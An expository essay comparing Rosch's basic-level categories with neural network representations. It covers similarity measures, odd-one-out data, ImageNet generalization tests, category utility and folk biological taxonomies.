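# Do neural networks form concepts at the human basic level, and does it help them generalize?

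## Category levels, network representations and the two questions

A person who sees a Dalmatian can correctly call it an animal, a dog or a Dalmatian, but nearly everyone says "dog". Psychologists call this favoured middle level the basic level. The level above it ("animal") is the superordinate level, and the one below it ("Dalmatian") is the subordinate level. Rosch, Mervis and colleagues set out this scheme in *Basic Objects in Natural Categories* (1976) and supported it with twelve experiments on how people describe, handle, recognize and name everyday objects.

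Artificial neural networks, the programs behind current image recognition and chatbots, also sort things into categories, and researchers disagree about whether they settle on the same middle level as people. Some hold that basic levels come from the structure of the world, so any good learner should find them. Others hold that basic levels depend on who is sorting and for what purpose, and that networks learn them from human labels and language. Researchers also disagree about whether the match matters. Some think a network with human-like concepts copes better with unfamiliar inputs and is more likely to do what its designers meant. Others think the resemblance is superficial, and that a network can match people's judgments of which things are alike while using rules no person would use.

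### The three levels

Category levels belong to a taxonomy, a hierarchy in which each category lies wholly inside the one above it, so every Dalmatian is a dog and every dog is an animal. Rosch and colleagues place the basic level at the most inclusive category whose members still have many attributes in common. Dogs meet this description because they have fur, four legs and a muzzle, they bark, and people pat and walk them in much the same way. Animals have almost no attributes in common, since they also include herrings and wasps. Dalmatians have little more in common than dogs do, apart from their spots, and poodles share nearly all of the same attributes.

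Real taxonomies have more than three levels. In *Principles of Categorization*, Rosch gives the example of collie, dog, mammal, animal and living thing, which differ along what she calls the vertical dimension of categories. Dog, cat, car and chair are equally general and differ along the horizontal dimension. Disputes about the basic level concern which level of the vertical dimension a person or a network treats as the default.

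### What a representation is and how to compare it with people

An image network turns a photograph's pixels into a list of numbers, and each of its layers computes a new list from the previous one. The list at a given layer is the network's representation, or embedding, of the photograph. In *Basic Level Categorization Facilitates Visual Object Recognition*, Wang and Cottrell (2015) retrained AlexNet, an image network with 4,096 numbers in each of the two layers before its output. One can picture each of these lists as a point in a space with 4,096 dimensions, where photographs that the network treats alike lie near each other.

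The individual numbers are of little use for comparing networks with people, because the 37th number in one network doesn't correspond to the 37th in another or to anything in a human head. Researchers therefore compare similarities between pairs of items. A common measure is cosine similarity, which treats each item's list of numbers as an arrow. It is calculated by multiplying two lists entry by entry, adding up the products, and dividing the sum by the product of the arrows' lengths. The result is 1 when the arrows point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

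Take three photographs, of a Dalmatian, a poodle and a truck, and suppose a network gives these similarities:

- Dalmatian and poodle: 0.8
- Dalmatian and truck: 0.3
- poodle and truck: 0.2

Representational similarity analysis compares two tables of such figures. *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* (Nili, Wingfield and colleagues, 2014) provides software for it. One table contains the network's similarity for every pair of images. The other contains similarities obtained from people, who either rate pairs or arrange pictures on a screen with similar ones close together. Each table is symmetric, so the researcher ranks only the entries above the diagonal, from most to least similar, and computes the correlation between the two sets of ranks (Spearman's rank correlation). If people rate the three pairs above at 9, 2 and 1 out of ten, the order matches the network's and the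 correlation is 1. If they rate them 9, 1 and 2, the correlation is 0.5.

Because only ranks are compared, it doesn't matter that people answer in points out of ten and networks in cosines. Ranks also allow comparisons between measurements that share no units. *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models* (2026) uses them to compare networks with human brain scans, electrode recordings from macaques and human similarity judgements, without fitting any parameter to the biological data. (It uses dissimilarities, one minus the correlation between two response patterns, which only reverses the scale.) A real study needs far more than three pairs. One of the picture sets in *Human alignment of neural network representations* (Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues, 2022) has 118 images and so 6,903 pairs. Many of those pairs combine things as different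 as a dog and a truck, so coarse divisions can account for much of the score.

### The odd-one-out task

In the odd-one-out task, people see three pictures and choose the one least like the other two, without giving any ratings. Muttenthaler and colleagues apply the same test to a network by computing the three pairwise cosine similarities, finding the most similar pair, and taking the remaining picture as the network's choice. In the example, the Dalmatian and poodle are the closest pair, with a similarity of 0.8, so the truck is the odd one out. The network's score is the share of triplets on which its choice matches a person's, and random guessing would score one third.

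The rule throws away how close the contest was. A graded version turns the similarities into probabilities by raising the number e to the power of each and dividing by the total:

P(truck is odd) = e^0.8 / (e^0.8 + e^0.3 + e^0.2) = 2.23 / 4.80 ≈ 0.46

The poodle gets 0.28 and the Dalmatian 0.25. These probabilities are surprisingly close to even for so easy a triplet because cosines can only range from −1 to 1, which limits the highest possible probability to 0.79. Training on human answers can widen the range of similarity values and so allow more extreme probabilities.

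Much of the human data comes from THINGS, a collection of pictures of 1,854 kinds of object. *THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets for investigating object representations* (Hebart, Contier and colleagues, 2023) reports 4.70 million odd-one-out choices by 12,340 people, covering a small sample of the 1.06 billion possible triplets. Some triplets are easy, such as cat, dog and candelabra, but people often disagree on others, such as knife, table and candelabra. From 25 answers to each of 1,000 triplets, researchers estimated that no model could match individual human choices more than 67.22% of the time, so a network that matches 60% is close to the maximum. Carelessness explains only part of the disagreement, because the estimated ceiling rose to about 86% when the same person saw the same triplet again. Memory probably raised that figure, since the repeat came only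 16 to 20 triplets later.

To choose the 1,854 objects in *THINGS*, Hebart, Dickter and colleagues (2019) started from concrete English nouns, showed a picture of each of 3,228 candidates to at least ten people and asked them to name it. They dropped 706 candidates because people used a more general word, such as "bird" for a picture of a blue jay. *Disentangling objects' contextual associations from perceptual and conceptual attributes* describes the 1,854 concepts as basic-level categories. That is roughly right, but Hebart, Dickter and colleagues expressly did not restrict the database to the basic level; they went by everyday naming. Because the filter removed many subordinate kinds, THINGS is much more informative about how people relate dogs to trucks than about how they relate Dalmatians to poodles.

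The third picture in a triplet determines which category level the triplet tests. A network that can only tell animals from vehicles can pick the odd one out from a Dalmatian, a poodle and a truck. If the truck is replaced with a cat, the network needs something like the category "dog", and if it is replaced with a second Dalmatian, the network must distinguish between breeds. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, collected human judgements of similar triplets in a dataset called Levels, which has separate triplets for broad differences between categories, fine differences within one category, and the boundaries between categories.

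Context also changes people's answers. *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (Born, Neuhäuser and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with pictures of a dog, a horse-drawn cart and a canoe. A model with fixed similarities picks the dog as the odd one out, since the other two are vehicles. People who saw the three beside a picture of a deer picked the canoe, since the other two have animals in them. One fixed set of similarities cannot give both answers. Representational alignment, the degree to which a network and people agree on which things are similar, is therefore always relative to a task and a setting.

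Both measures use the network's similarities unchanged. A linear probe instead tests whether a distinction is present in the representation at all. The researcher freezes the network, feeds its representations to a simple classifier that multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results, and trains only those weights, say to separate dogs from everything else. If the probe then works on new pictures, the representation contained the distinction in a form that is easy to extract, even if raw similarity hardly reflected it. Muttenthaler and colleagues trained a variant of the probe that stretches and rotates the whole space to fit people's odd-one-out choices, and tested it on objects left out of that training. They also found that the two kinds of measure can give different results. In classifiers trained in the standard way, the output layer agreed better with human choices than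 the layer before it, but that advantage disappeared when they used the layers as input to simple classifiers for new tasks.

### Four things "carving at the basic level" could mean

Medin and Waxman, in *Conceptual organization*, list several signs by which psychologists recognize the basic level in people. Adults prefer its names, its categories stand out as clusters of similar things, children learn its words first, and adults identify things at that level fastest. The signs mostly point to the same level, which is why one term has been enough (plants and animals are a known trouble spot). Nothing guarantees the same agreement in a network. At least four different findings could stand behind the claim that a network carves the world at the basic level:

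- It names things there. Given a picture of a Dalmatian and a free choice of words, it answers "dog".
- It forms its tightest clusters there. "Tightest" needs some care, because a narrower category almost always has more similar members. What counts is where similarity drops. Suppose two Dalmatians score 0.9, a Dalmatian and a poodle 0.8, a Dalmatian and a cat 0.4. The big drop comes at the edge of "dog". Had the poodle scored 0.5, it would have come at the edge of "Dalmatian".
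- It learns that level first. Wang and Cottrell cite work in which children sorted basic-level categories almost without error from the age of two and a half but managed subordinate ones only at five and a half. For a network, one stops training at intervals and checks which distinctions it can already make.
- It extends a new word to that level. Show it one Dalmatian with the made-up label "dax" and see whether it applies the word to other Dalmatians only, to all dogs, or to all animals.

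A network can do one of these without the others. A model trained on captions may answer "dog" because people write "dog" in captions, regardless of its internal similarities. The reverse case occurs in the most widely used image training set.

### ImageNet and the tests of unfamiliar input

ImageNet is a collection of labelled photographs arranged by WordNet, a database that organizes English words by meaning. Most experiments use the subset made for a yearly competition, which has 1,000 classes and about 1.2 million training images (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*). The organizers chose the classes so that none contains another. For 2012 they replaced 90 classes with dog breeds to require finer distinctions, which brought the number of breeds to 120. A standard ImageNet classifier therefore has an output for "Dalmatian" but none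 for "dog". It cannot name a dog at the basic level, though its representations of the breeds may still form a tight cluster.

WordNet does not mark which of its levels is basic, so *Is it a Fruit, an Apple or a Granny Smith?* (2019) treats this as something for a program to predict. Wang and Cottrell had crowd workers judge all 1,860 nodes of the competition's tree and settled disagreements by hand. They ended with 308 basic categories at very different heights, such as 2 for "wolf", 5 for "dog" and 9 for "fish". This implies that at least about 700 of the 1,000 classes lie below the basic level. The 118 dog classes they counted contain nearly 148,000 pictures, more than a tenth of the total.

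Depth in the tree is thus a poor guide to psychological level. The tree also groups things that look nothing alike. Santurkar, Tsipras and Mądry (2020) point out in *BREEDS* that it groups umbrellas with roofs as "coverings". They rebuilt the hierarchy by hand around visual appearance before using it.

Their purpose was to test networks on out-of-distribution inputs, which differ systematically from the training data. Work on human-like representations repeatedly uses five such tests.

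| Test | What is unfamiliar | How the set came about |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A | Natural photographs that mislead classifiers | 7,500 pictures in 200 ImageNet classes, filtered to keep a standard network's errors |
| ImageNet-R | Paintings, cartoons, sculptures and other renditions | Non-photographic pictures of ImageNet classes |
| ImageNet-Sketch | Black-and-white sketches | Drawings of ImageNet classes |
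| ObjectNet | Backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints | New crowd-sourced photographs with these three under control |
| BREEDS | Subordinate kinds absent from training | ImageNet classes merged into broader ones, then split between training and test |

To collect dragonfly pictures for ImageNet-A, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, downloaded 81,413 images, removed every one that their networks classified correctly or came close to classifying correctly, thinned out repeated kinds of error, and picked 80 by hand. They estimated human accuracy on ImageNet-A at about 90%. Networks of that generation score low partly because the pictures were selected to fool such networks, although the pictures also fooled networks not used in the filtering. *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models* (2021) contrasts this method with that of ObjectNet,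 whose creators varied the photographic conditions and did not select pictures that networks misclassified.

BREEDS comes closest to the subject of category levels. A network learns "dog" from poodles and terriers and then has to recognize a Dalmatian as a dog. Santurkar and colleagues checked that people can do this from the pictures alone by showing annotators unnamed groups of images and asking them to place new ones. The annotators' accuracy fell only slightly when the new images came from unseen kinds, while the accuracy of the standard networks of 2020 mostly fell by more than 30%. But the four BREEDS tasks do not isolate the basic level. One has classes as broad as "mammal" and "appliance", and another has narrower ones such as "ape" and "bear".

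What counts as "unfamiliar" also depends on what a network has already seen. Sketches are out-of-distribution for a network trained on ImageNet photographs, but they may not be for one trained on billions of pictures from the web. If the second network scores high on sketches, that may reflect exposure more than an ability to generalize.

### Robust behaviour and intended behaviour

All five tests measure accuracy, so a network counts as robust here if its accuracy holds up when the data shift. Intended generalization is a stricter standard. It requires the network to follow the rule its designers had in mind on new inputs, not another rule that fits the training data equally well.

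The usual cause is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the right answer in training but is not what the task is about. Cows tend to stand in green pastures, so a network can learn to answer "cow" from the grass. Hendrycks and colleagues found classifiers linking snow with shovels and feeders with hummingbirds. Such a network answers correctly as long as the feature and the object appear together, so even thousands of new photographs of cows on grass will not expose the shortcut. Exposing it takes a photograph of the object without the feature, such as a cow on a beach.

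Category levels raise the same problem even when the background contains no shortcut. Suppose a delivery robot is meant to stop for dogs, but its training pictures show only Dalmatians and poodles. "Stop for Dalmatians and poodles", "stop for dogs" and "stop for animals" all fit the data perfectly. If the robot also stops for beagles, it has not learned the narrowest rule, and it has passed a fair test of robustness to new breeds. Finding out whether its rule is about dogs or about animals requires a test with another animal, such as a cat.

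## The view that basic levels lie in the structure of the world

In 1964 the anthropologist Edmund Leach wrote that a young child's surroundings contain no intrinsically separate things, and that adults teach the child a grid of names that divides those surroundings into things. Rosch and colleagues quoted this passage as the view they meant to refute. The view had wide support. Tversky and Hemenway recall that people once thought category groupings were conventional and differed from culture to culture. If Leach was right, the category "dog" is a convention among English speakers, and a network could learn it only from people who use it.

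Rosch and colleagues replied that the grid would be arbitrary only in a world without structure. Following the psychologist W. R. Garner, they defined a set of things as having no structure if every combination of attributes is equally common. In such a world, furry creatures would have wings as often as feathered ones, so an observer could not use feathers to predict wings. In the actual world, attributes form bundles with gaps between them. Feathers, wings and beaks mostly occur together, and things that look like chairs are much easier to sit on than things that look like cats.

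Bundles of correlated features alone don't single out one level, since "animal", "bird" and "sparrow" all match such bundles to some degree. Rosch therefore adds a principle of cognitive economy. People want to learn as much as possible about a thing from its category, which favours many narrow categories. They also want to ignore differences that don't matter for what they are doing, which favours a few broad ones. A basic-level category such as "chair" is a compromise between these aims. People learn little about an item from knowing that it is furniture, and hardly more from knowing that it is a kitchen chair than from knowing that it is a chair.

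### The experiments of 1976

To find out how many attributes the members of a category share, Rosch and colleagues asked 200 students to list every attribute they could think of for objects named at three levels. Twenty students saw each name, and an attribute counted if at least six of them listed it. Seven judges then checked the lists, and the researchers added or removed an attribute only when all seven agreed. In a second experiment, people described the muscle movements they make when they use each object. A movement counted as shared only if at least four people described the same movement of the same body part at the same point in the sequence.

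| Taxonomy | Attributes: superordinate | Attributes: basic | Attributes: subordinate | Movements: superordinate | Movements: basic | Movements: subordinate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musical instrument | 1 | 8.3 | 8.7 | 0 | 16.7 | 16.2 |
| Fruit | 3 | 8.3 | 9.5 | 4 | 21.3 | 20.5 |
| Tool | 3 | 8.7 | 9.2 | 2 | 19.2 | 18.0 |
| Clothing | 2 | 8.3 | 9.7 | 2 | 19.0 | 19.2 |
| Furniture | 0 | 7.0 | 7.8 | 1 | 11.7 | 12.3 |
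| Vehicle | 1 | 11.7 | 16.8 | 1 | 18.0 | 18.2 |

Both counts rise sharply from the superordinate level to the basic level and mostly change little below it. Furniture as a whole had no attributes in common, while chairs had eight, including legs, a seat and a back. "Kitchen chair" added none, and "living-room chair" added only that it is large and soft and has a cushion. Vehicles fit this pattern less well, because specific types such as sports cars and city buses had about five more attributes than cars and buses in general. The table leaves out trees, fish and birds, where categories such as "tree" rather than "oak" behaved like the basic level, which surprised the researchers.

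Lists like these could reflect how people store words rather than what the objects are like. To check this, two people went to shops, streets, an aquarium and picture books, found 20 examples of each of nine kinds of object, and listed the attributes of what they saw. Their lists included every attribute on the judges' lists, plus about one new attribute per kind. This rules out memory for names as the explanation, but the two observers still knew what kind of object they were looking at, which could have influenced what they listed.

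The experiments on shape rely less on what people know. Rosch and colleagues collected at least 100 pictures for each of 16 basic categories, such as cars, shirts and dogs, picked four of each at random from the usable ones, and traced their outlines. They adjusted the outlines to the same size and orientation, laid one over another, and had a computer divide the shared area by the area not shared. For 15 of the 16 categories, outlines from the same basic category overlapped more than outlines from different basic categories under the same superordinate. Two cars, for example, match better than a car and a motorcycle. Comparing more similar objects, such as two sports cars, improved the overlap in five of six cases, but in all six the improvement was smaller than the one from superordinate to basic.

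The researchers then averaged pairs of objects by drawing a line halfway between their outlines, and asked students to place each drawing in one of eight broad categories and guess what it was. Out of 32 averages of two things of the same basic kind, students placed 27 correctly and named 25. When the two things were of different kinds, such as a chair and a table, students placed only 11 correctly. Guessing would have given four, but without the drawings in which one of the two objects was still recognizable, students did no better than chance. Chairs apparently have an average shape that furniture as a whole lacks. Averages within a subordinate category were no easier to recognize than averages across two subordinates of the same basic kind.

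These two experiments matter most for the question of networks, because an image network has access to outlines but photographs don't record how people bend their knees to sit down.

The remaining experiments tested whether people use the level at which the bundles are richest. In one, 45 students heard a name, saw a photograph half a second later, and pressed a key to say whether the two matched. They took 535 milliseconds on average to confirm a basic name, 591 for a superordinate name and 659 for a subordinate one. In another, students looked for the side of a card that showed an object behind a patchy mask. They were right 81% of the time with no hint, 90% after hearing the basic name and 88% after the subordinate name. The superordinate name didn't help, with students right 69% of the time, which fits the idea that people can picture a chair in advance but not furniture.

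The most lopsided result came from free naming, where all but 23 of some 1,600 names that students wrote under pictures were basic-level. Some students had a packet with two kinds of each object, and they still wrote "chair" even though it did not distinguish one chair from the other. In nine of the 15 comparisons the researchers could make, the superordinate word is more frequent in written English than the basic one, but students avoided it anyway, so they were not just choosing the most common word. They also knew nearly all of the more specific names when asked.

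Rosch and colleagues tested children with an early version of the odd-one-out task, in which a child pointed to the two pictures that were the same kind of thing. When two pictures showed the same basic kind, such as two cats beside a car, three-year-olds were right 99% of the time. When the matching pair shared only a superordinate category, such as a cat and a dog beside a car, they were right 55% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. Four-year-olds reached 96% on these harder sets. Knowing the names can't explain the three-year-olds' success with basic pairs, since they could correctly name only 65% of the basic pairs they sorted.

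Together, the experiments are strong evidence that one level stands out in many ways for furniture, tools, clothes and similar things, but weaker evidence about where that level comes from. All the adults were American students who had grown up with the words "chair" and "car", and adults who have used a category all their lives will have learned to notice what its members share. The researchers tried to address this by studying American Sign Language, whose users live among the same objects as English speakers but whose vocabulary then had fewer fixed signs for them. For the man-made objects and fruit, signs existed for 90% of the basic categories, 33% of the superordinate ones and 8% of the subordinate ones. This suggests that a language needs basic names most, although four informants are a small sample.

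### Cue validity and why it favours the broadest category

If the basic level lies in the pattern of attributes, we should be able to calculate it from that pattern without asking people which names they prefer. Rosch and colleagues proposed to do this with cue validity. The cue validity of wings for "bird" is the probability that something with wings is a bird, or P(bird | wings). The cue validity of the category "bird" is the sum of these probabilities over all its attributes. They argued that this sum is highest at the basic level.

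Every bird is also an animal, so P(animal | wings) can't be lower than P(bird | wings). The same is true of beaks, feathers and every other attribute. When these probabilities are added up over the same attributes, the broader category therefore always scores at least as high. The psychologist Gregory Murphy published this objection in 1982, and Corter and Gluck (1992) took it as their starting point in *Explaining Basic Categories*.

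A miniature world of eight items shows the problem: two breeds each of dog and cat, and two models each of car and truck. The items form four pairs (dogs, cats, cars, trucks) within two halves (animals and vehicles). One feature with two values, living or lifeless, separates the halves. Each pair has two features that nothing else has; dogs, for instance, bark and wag their tails. Each item also has one unique feature, such as the Dalmatian's spots. Adding up the cue validities of every feature found in a category gives 9 for each half, 4.5 for each pair and 2.25 for each item, so the halves score highest.

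Rosch and colleagues partly anticipated this, saying in a footnote that their total is not a true probability and depends on how many attributes the category's members have in common. If one counts only features shared by every member, the halves drop to 1, because animals here have nothing in common except being alive. The pairs get 2.5 and the items 2.25, so the peak falls at the pairs, as Rosch wanted. But a second distinguishing feature for each item would lift the items to 3.25 and leave the pairs at 2.5, moving the peak to the items. The rule also excludes any attribute that even one member lacks, while most real attributes hold for most members but not all. Rosch and colleagues noted that the attributes on their own lists were not true of every conceivable example.

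Reversing the probability doesn't help, because a score based on how well the category predicts the feature tends to favour the narrowest categories. For example, P(flies | robin) is higher than P(flies | bird), since some birds can't fly. In 1983 G. V. Jones suggested multiplying the two probabilities. When Corter and Gluck tried the product on attribute lists from the 1976 study, it was highest for the superordinate category in seven of nine cases.

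### Category utility

In *Machine Generalization and Human Categorization*, a paper from the mid-1980s that went online much later, Corter and Gluck (2013) start from the idea that categories are useful because they help people guess an object's features, as when knowing that something is a dog helps a person guess what else is true of it. Category utility measures how much knowing the category improves these guesses.

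The calculation assumes that people guess each outcome about as often as it occurs, which is roughly what they do in experiments. Suppose 60% of newspapers have a picture on the front page. Someone who guesses "picture" 60% of the time and "no picture" 40% of the time will be right with probability 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52. If 90% of tabloids have a picture, then knowing that a paper is a tabloid raises this to 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, a gain of 0.30. All newspapers use black ink, so ink color adds nothing to the gain. The calculation then multiplies the gain by the share of newspapers that are tabloids, because the gain applies only to them.

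For a whole level of a taxonomy, one adds up the gains over all features and averages over the categories at that level:

score = (1/n) × Σ_c P(c) × Σ_f Σ_v [P(f = v | c)² − P(f = v)²]

Here n is the number of categories at the level, P(c) is the share of items in category c, and the inner sums run over every feature f and each of its possible values v.

In the miniature world, two of the eight items bark. Without knowing the category, one guesses correctly whether an item barks with probability (1/4)² + (3/4)² = 0.625. Learning which pair the item belongs to makes the answer certain, a gain of 0.375. There are eight such pair features, so together they contribute 3.0. Learning only the half is less useful. If the item is a vehicle, it certainly doesn't bark, and the gain is again 0.375. If it is an animal, the chance of barking is even and the guess is right half the time, which is 0.125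 worse than before. Each half has four features of one kind and four of the other, so the total is 4 × 0.375 − 4 × 0.125 = 1.0. The other features work the same way:

| Level | Categories | Gain from the half feature | Gain from pair features | Gain from item features | Total gain | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halves | 2 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.25 | 1.75 | 0.875 |
| Pairs | 4 | 0.5 | 3.0 | 0.75 | 4.25 | 1.06 |
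| Single items | 8 | 0.5 | 3.0 | 1.75 | 5.25 | 0.66 |

All categories at a level are the same size here, so the score is the total gain divided by the number of categories. It is highest for the pairs, which correspond to "dog" and "car".

The total gain, however, keeps rising as the categories get narrower, because a narrower category never makes features harder to predict on average. The peak in the middle comes from dividing by n, the number of categories. This division penalizes each extra category, as cognitive economy does in Rosch's account. A stronger or weaker penalty would move the peak, and we can't determine the right strength by examining the eight items.

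Corter and Gluck tested the formula on the 1976 attribute lists for fruit, furniture and musical instruments, which Tversky and Hemenway had published. The basic level scored higher than the subordinate level for fruit (1.13 against 0.69), furniture (1.54 against 0.84) and instruments (1.37 against 0.71). All nine basic categories came out on top. This result is weaker than it seems, because the calculation treated each superordinate category as the entire world. If everything is a fruit, learning that something is a fruit provides no information, so the superordinate level automatically scored zero.

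To give the superordinate level a chance of ranking highest, Corter and Gluck compared each taxonomy with an invented one of the same size that shared no features with it. The number of correct cases fell from nine to five. The furniture cases were correct, but musical instruments in general ranked above drums, and "fruit" ranked above all three fruits. When the invented category shared two features with fruit, apples and peaches ranked above "fruit" again, but grapes did not. Corter and Gluck considered the first version unrealistic because real fruit shares features such as sweetness with other things, which seems fair. Still, the fruit was the same in both calculations, and the results changed because it was compared with something different.

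Laboratory categories give a cleaner test because the experimenter chooses the features. In 1983 Hoffmann and Ziessler taught three groups of people made-up names for eight simple drawings. Each group learned a hierarchy of two broad, four middle and eight narrow categories, but the groups' drawings differed in which categories shared features. People were fastest with the broad names in one hierarchy, the middle names in another and the narrow names in the third. In two of the hierarchies, category utility was highest at the level where people were fastest. In the hierarchy where they were fastest with the broad names, the broad and middle levels tied at 0.38.

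This is the best evidence that the structure of features can produce a basic level by itself. Nobody had learned the names as a child or seen some of them more often than others in print, and the preferred level changed when the arrangement of features changed. But the formula did not fully predict response times. In 1982, Murphy and Smith had taught people a hierarchy of 16 imaginary tools, and people responded fastest at the middle level, which also had the highest score. The levels above and below had almost the same score (0.31 and 0.30), yet people took 879 milliseconds to respond to the broad names and 723 to the narrow ones.

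A program can also use category utility to find such categories without being given any names. Douglas Fisher's 1987 program COBWEB does this by taking in items one at a time and grouping them so that the average score is as high as possible. A person still has to supply the list of features.

### Which features count

The level that the formula picks as basic depends heavily on that list. In the miniature world each item has one feature of its own, but a closer look might turn up more, such as the Dalmatian's ear shape, gait and coat length. Each additional feature per item adds about 0.188 to the score of the pairs and 0.219 to the score of the single items. The two levels tie at 3.5 when each item has fourteen features of its own, and at fifteen the single items lead, 3.72 to 3.69. For anyone who knows that much about individual breeds and models, the formula puts the basic level at "Dalmatian".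 Real experts move in this direction. Tanaka and Taylor (1991) found that experts identified things in their own field as quickly at the subordinate level as at the basic level.

Moving the peak up takes a much smaller change. Adding two more features that separate animals from vehicles, such as breathing and eating, raises the halves to 1.375 and the pairs to only 1.31. Living, breathing and eating are arguably almost the same fact counted three times. Corter and Gluck acknowledge that the formula adds up features whether or not they are correlated, and gives a striking feature no more weight than a trivial one.

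Once a set of features is fixed, the level at which category utility peaks is a matter of fact, but the items themselves do not determine which features to count. A Dalmatian and a truck both weigh less than a hundred tonnes, get wet in the rain and are more than a mile from the moon. If such facts counted as much as any others, one could make almost any two things similar. Murphy and Medin argued in 1985 that people choose and weigh features using theories, meaning their beliefs about why things are as they are. For example, people think of wings and hollow bones as belonging together because both help a bird to fly. On this account, similarity is at least as much a result of having a category as a reason for forming it.

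Rosch came to a similar worry independently. She had at first thought of attributes as present in the real world, but when she reread her students' lists, she found three kinds that did not fit this view. "Seat" means little as part of an object until one knows that the object is a chair. "Large" is true of a piano compared with other furniture but not compared with buildings. "You eat on it", said of a table, presupposes a good deal of knowledge about people and meals. She concluded that people may define attributes partly to make their existing categories look distinct, which would make some of the evidence from the attribute lists circular.

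Rosch still held that basic levels lie in the structure of the world. By structure she meant structure in the world as perceived by a creature with particular senses and a particular body, and she granted that a dog or a bat would find different bundles of attributes. But once a creature can perceive wings and feathers, whether they occur together does not depend on the creature. People can overlook or exaggerate a correlation, but they can't create one. The overlap between objects' outlines supports her on this point better than the attribute lists do, because two chair outlines overlap whether or not anyone describes a chair, although researchers did choose to compare shape and discard size.

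Corter and Gluck instead reply to Murphy and Medin that people learn which features go with which category even when no theory connects them. The experiments with meaningless drawings show this, as do everyday superstitions. They also pass on a suggestion from a reviewer of their paper that theories help to determine which features are relevant, and learning by similarity then works on those features. This is probably the most that the structural view can claim. On this view, a network should arrive at the human basic level if the features it picks up are distributed over objects in roughly the same way as the features people notice. If it relies on texture or background where people rely on shape and use, the same formula could give a different level.

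### Infants and broad categories

Rosch and colleagues predicted that children would learn basic categories first. The sorting experiment seemed to confirm this, but its youngest participants were three years old, and its picture sets had a flaw. In a basic-level set the odd picture always came from the other superordinate category, so a child needed only to tell animals from vehicles. The three-year-olds' poor results on the harder sets show that they had trouble grouping a cat with a dog, but don't establish that they had learned "cat" before "animal".

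Later research with younger children often found the opposite order. *Use of superordinate labels yields more robust and human-like visual representations* (Ahn, Zelinsky and Lupyan, 2021) cites studies from 1991 and 2000 in which infants and young children learned general categories first, as well as others in which basic categories were easier to learn. Smith and Heise also judge that the developmental evidence as a whole does not fit a one-way trend from basic to superordinate categories.

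Part of the conflict comes from comparing different abilities. An infant who treats animals differently from vehicles distinguishes them without naming them. When children start to name things, they mostly use basic words. In the 1976 study, 30 three-year-olds produced 270 names for pictures, and all but one were at the basic level, including the wrong ones (many called grapes "blueberries"). Some of that may reflect how adults talk to children.

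Category utility offers another way to reconcile the findings. If an infant notices only the feature that separates the halves of the miniature world, the halves score 0.25, the pairs 0.125 and the single items 0.06. A learner who has picked up few features should therefore start with broad categories and move to narrower ones as it notices more. On this account, categories are still linked to correlated features, but the best level depends on how many features the learner has noticed.

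Rosch later held that her principles explain how categories form in a culture, not how children born into that culture acquire them. This removes the conflict with the infant studies, but it also gives up the 1976 paper's prediction that basic categories should universally be the first learned, which now looks wrong for infants.

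## Folk taxonomies, expertise and the view that basic levels depend on the sorter

The adults in the 1976 experiments had all grown up among much the same shops, pets and parks. Before those experiments, anthropologists collecting the names of plants and animals in farming and forest communities had also reported a favoured middle level. *Inductive Reasoning in Folkbiological Thought* (Coley, Medin and colleagues, 1996) recounts that Rosch's group set out to test an idea that the anthropologist Brent Berlin had developed with the botanists Dennis Breedlove and Peter Raven. Both groups thought that one level stands out because nature has gaps there. For most plants and animals, however, the two groups found different basic levels, and people who think the basic level depends on the sorter usually start from that mismatch.

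### Berlin's ranks

A folk taxonomy is the hierarchy of named plant and animal kinds that a community uses in daily life. In 1973 Berlin, Breedlove and Raven proposed that these hierarchies have the same build everywhere. The kinds differ from place to place, since people name what lives around them, but the ranks recur. Atran, Estin and colleagues (1997), in *Generic Species and Basic Levels*, put the usual number of ranks between three and six. Their examples come from Michigan and from the Itza' Maya of Petén, a rainforest region in Guatemala:

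| Rank | Michigan example | Itza' example, translated | Usual form of the name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kingdom | plant | animal | sometimes no name at all |
| Life form | tree | bird (the Itza' include bats) | one simple word |
| Generic | oak | vulture | one simple word |
| Specific | red oak | black vulture | generic name plus a modifier |
| Varietal | common red oak | red-headed black vulture | specific name plus another modifier |

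The name "red oak" shows that the tree is a kind of oak, but the name "oak" doesn't show that an oak is a tree. Some specific kinds have simple names, though, such as "tabby" and "winesap" (an apple).

Berlin held that the generic rank is the core of every folk taxonomy. People offer generic names first and use them most in ordinary talk. Children may also learn them first, as Brian Stross reported in 1973 among speakers of Tzeltal, a Mayan language of highland Chiapas in Mexico. In 1992 Berlin called generic kinds "beacons on the landscape of biological reality", but he defined them more carefully, by the smallest gaps between organisms that people can easily recognize in a particular habitat. Which gaps are easy to recognize presumably depends on the person.

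The theory applies only to living things. Rosch treated "chair" and "dog" as categories of the same generality, but Atran and colleagues deny that artefacts have ranks. On their view, we can't infer anything about chairs and cars from the fact that each is one step below a broader category, furniture for chairs and vehicles for cars.

### Matching local names to species

If generic kinds follow gaps in nature, people who have never read any zoology should divide animals roughly as zoologists do. The best-known evidence comes from New Guinea. The biologist Ernst Mayr, who lived among villagers in its mountains in the late 1920s, recalled that they had 136 names for the 137 bird species he distinguished. In 1966 Jared Diamond reported 110 local names for the 120 bird species he identified around one village, with a few similar species sharing a name. In both cases a trained outsider listed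 the area's species, asked residents what they called them, and compared the two lists.

Leach's view that names impose an arbitrary grid can't easily explain such figures, since villagers and museum zoologists sorted the birds in nearly the same way without consulting each other. But birds are a favourable case. Atran and colleagues say generic kinds fit scientific genera or species best for conspicuous organisms, such as larger vertebrates and flowering plants. In other cases, one generic name may cover the local members of a whole family, as "vulture" does, or of a whole order, as "bat" does. The fit is especially loose for insects and other invertebrates.

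The counts also depend on whom the anthropologists asked. Coley and colleagues complain that anthropologists sometimes collected names quite informally, and that readers often can't tell whether the informants were typical of the community or its best naturalists. Anthropologists rarely studied how much people within one community differ.

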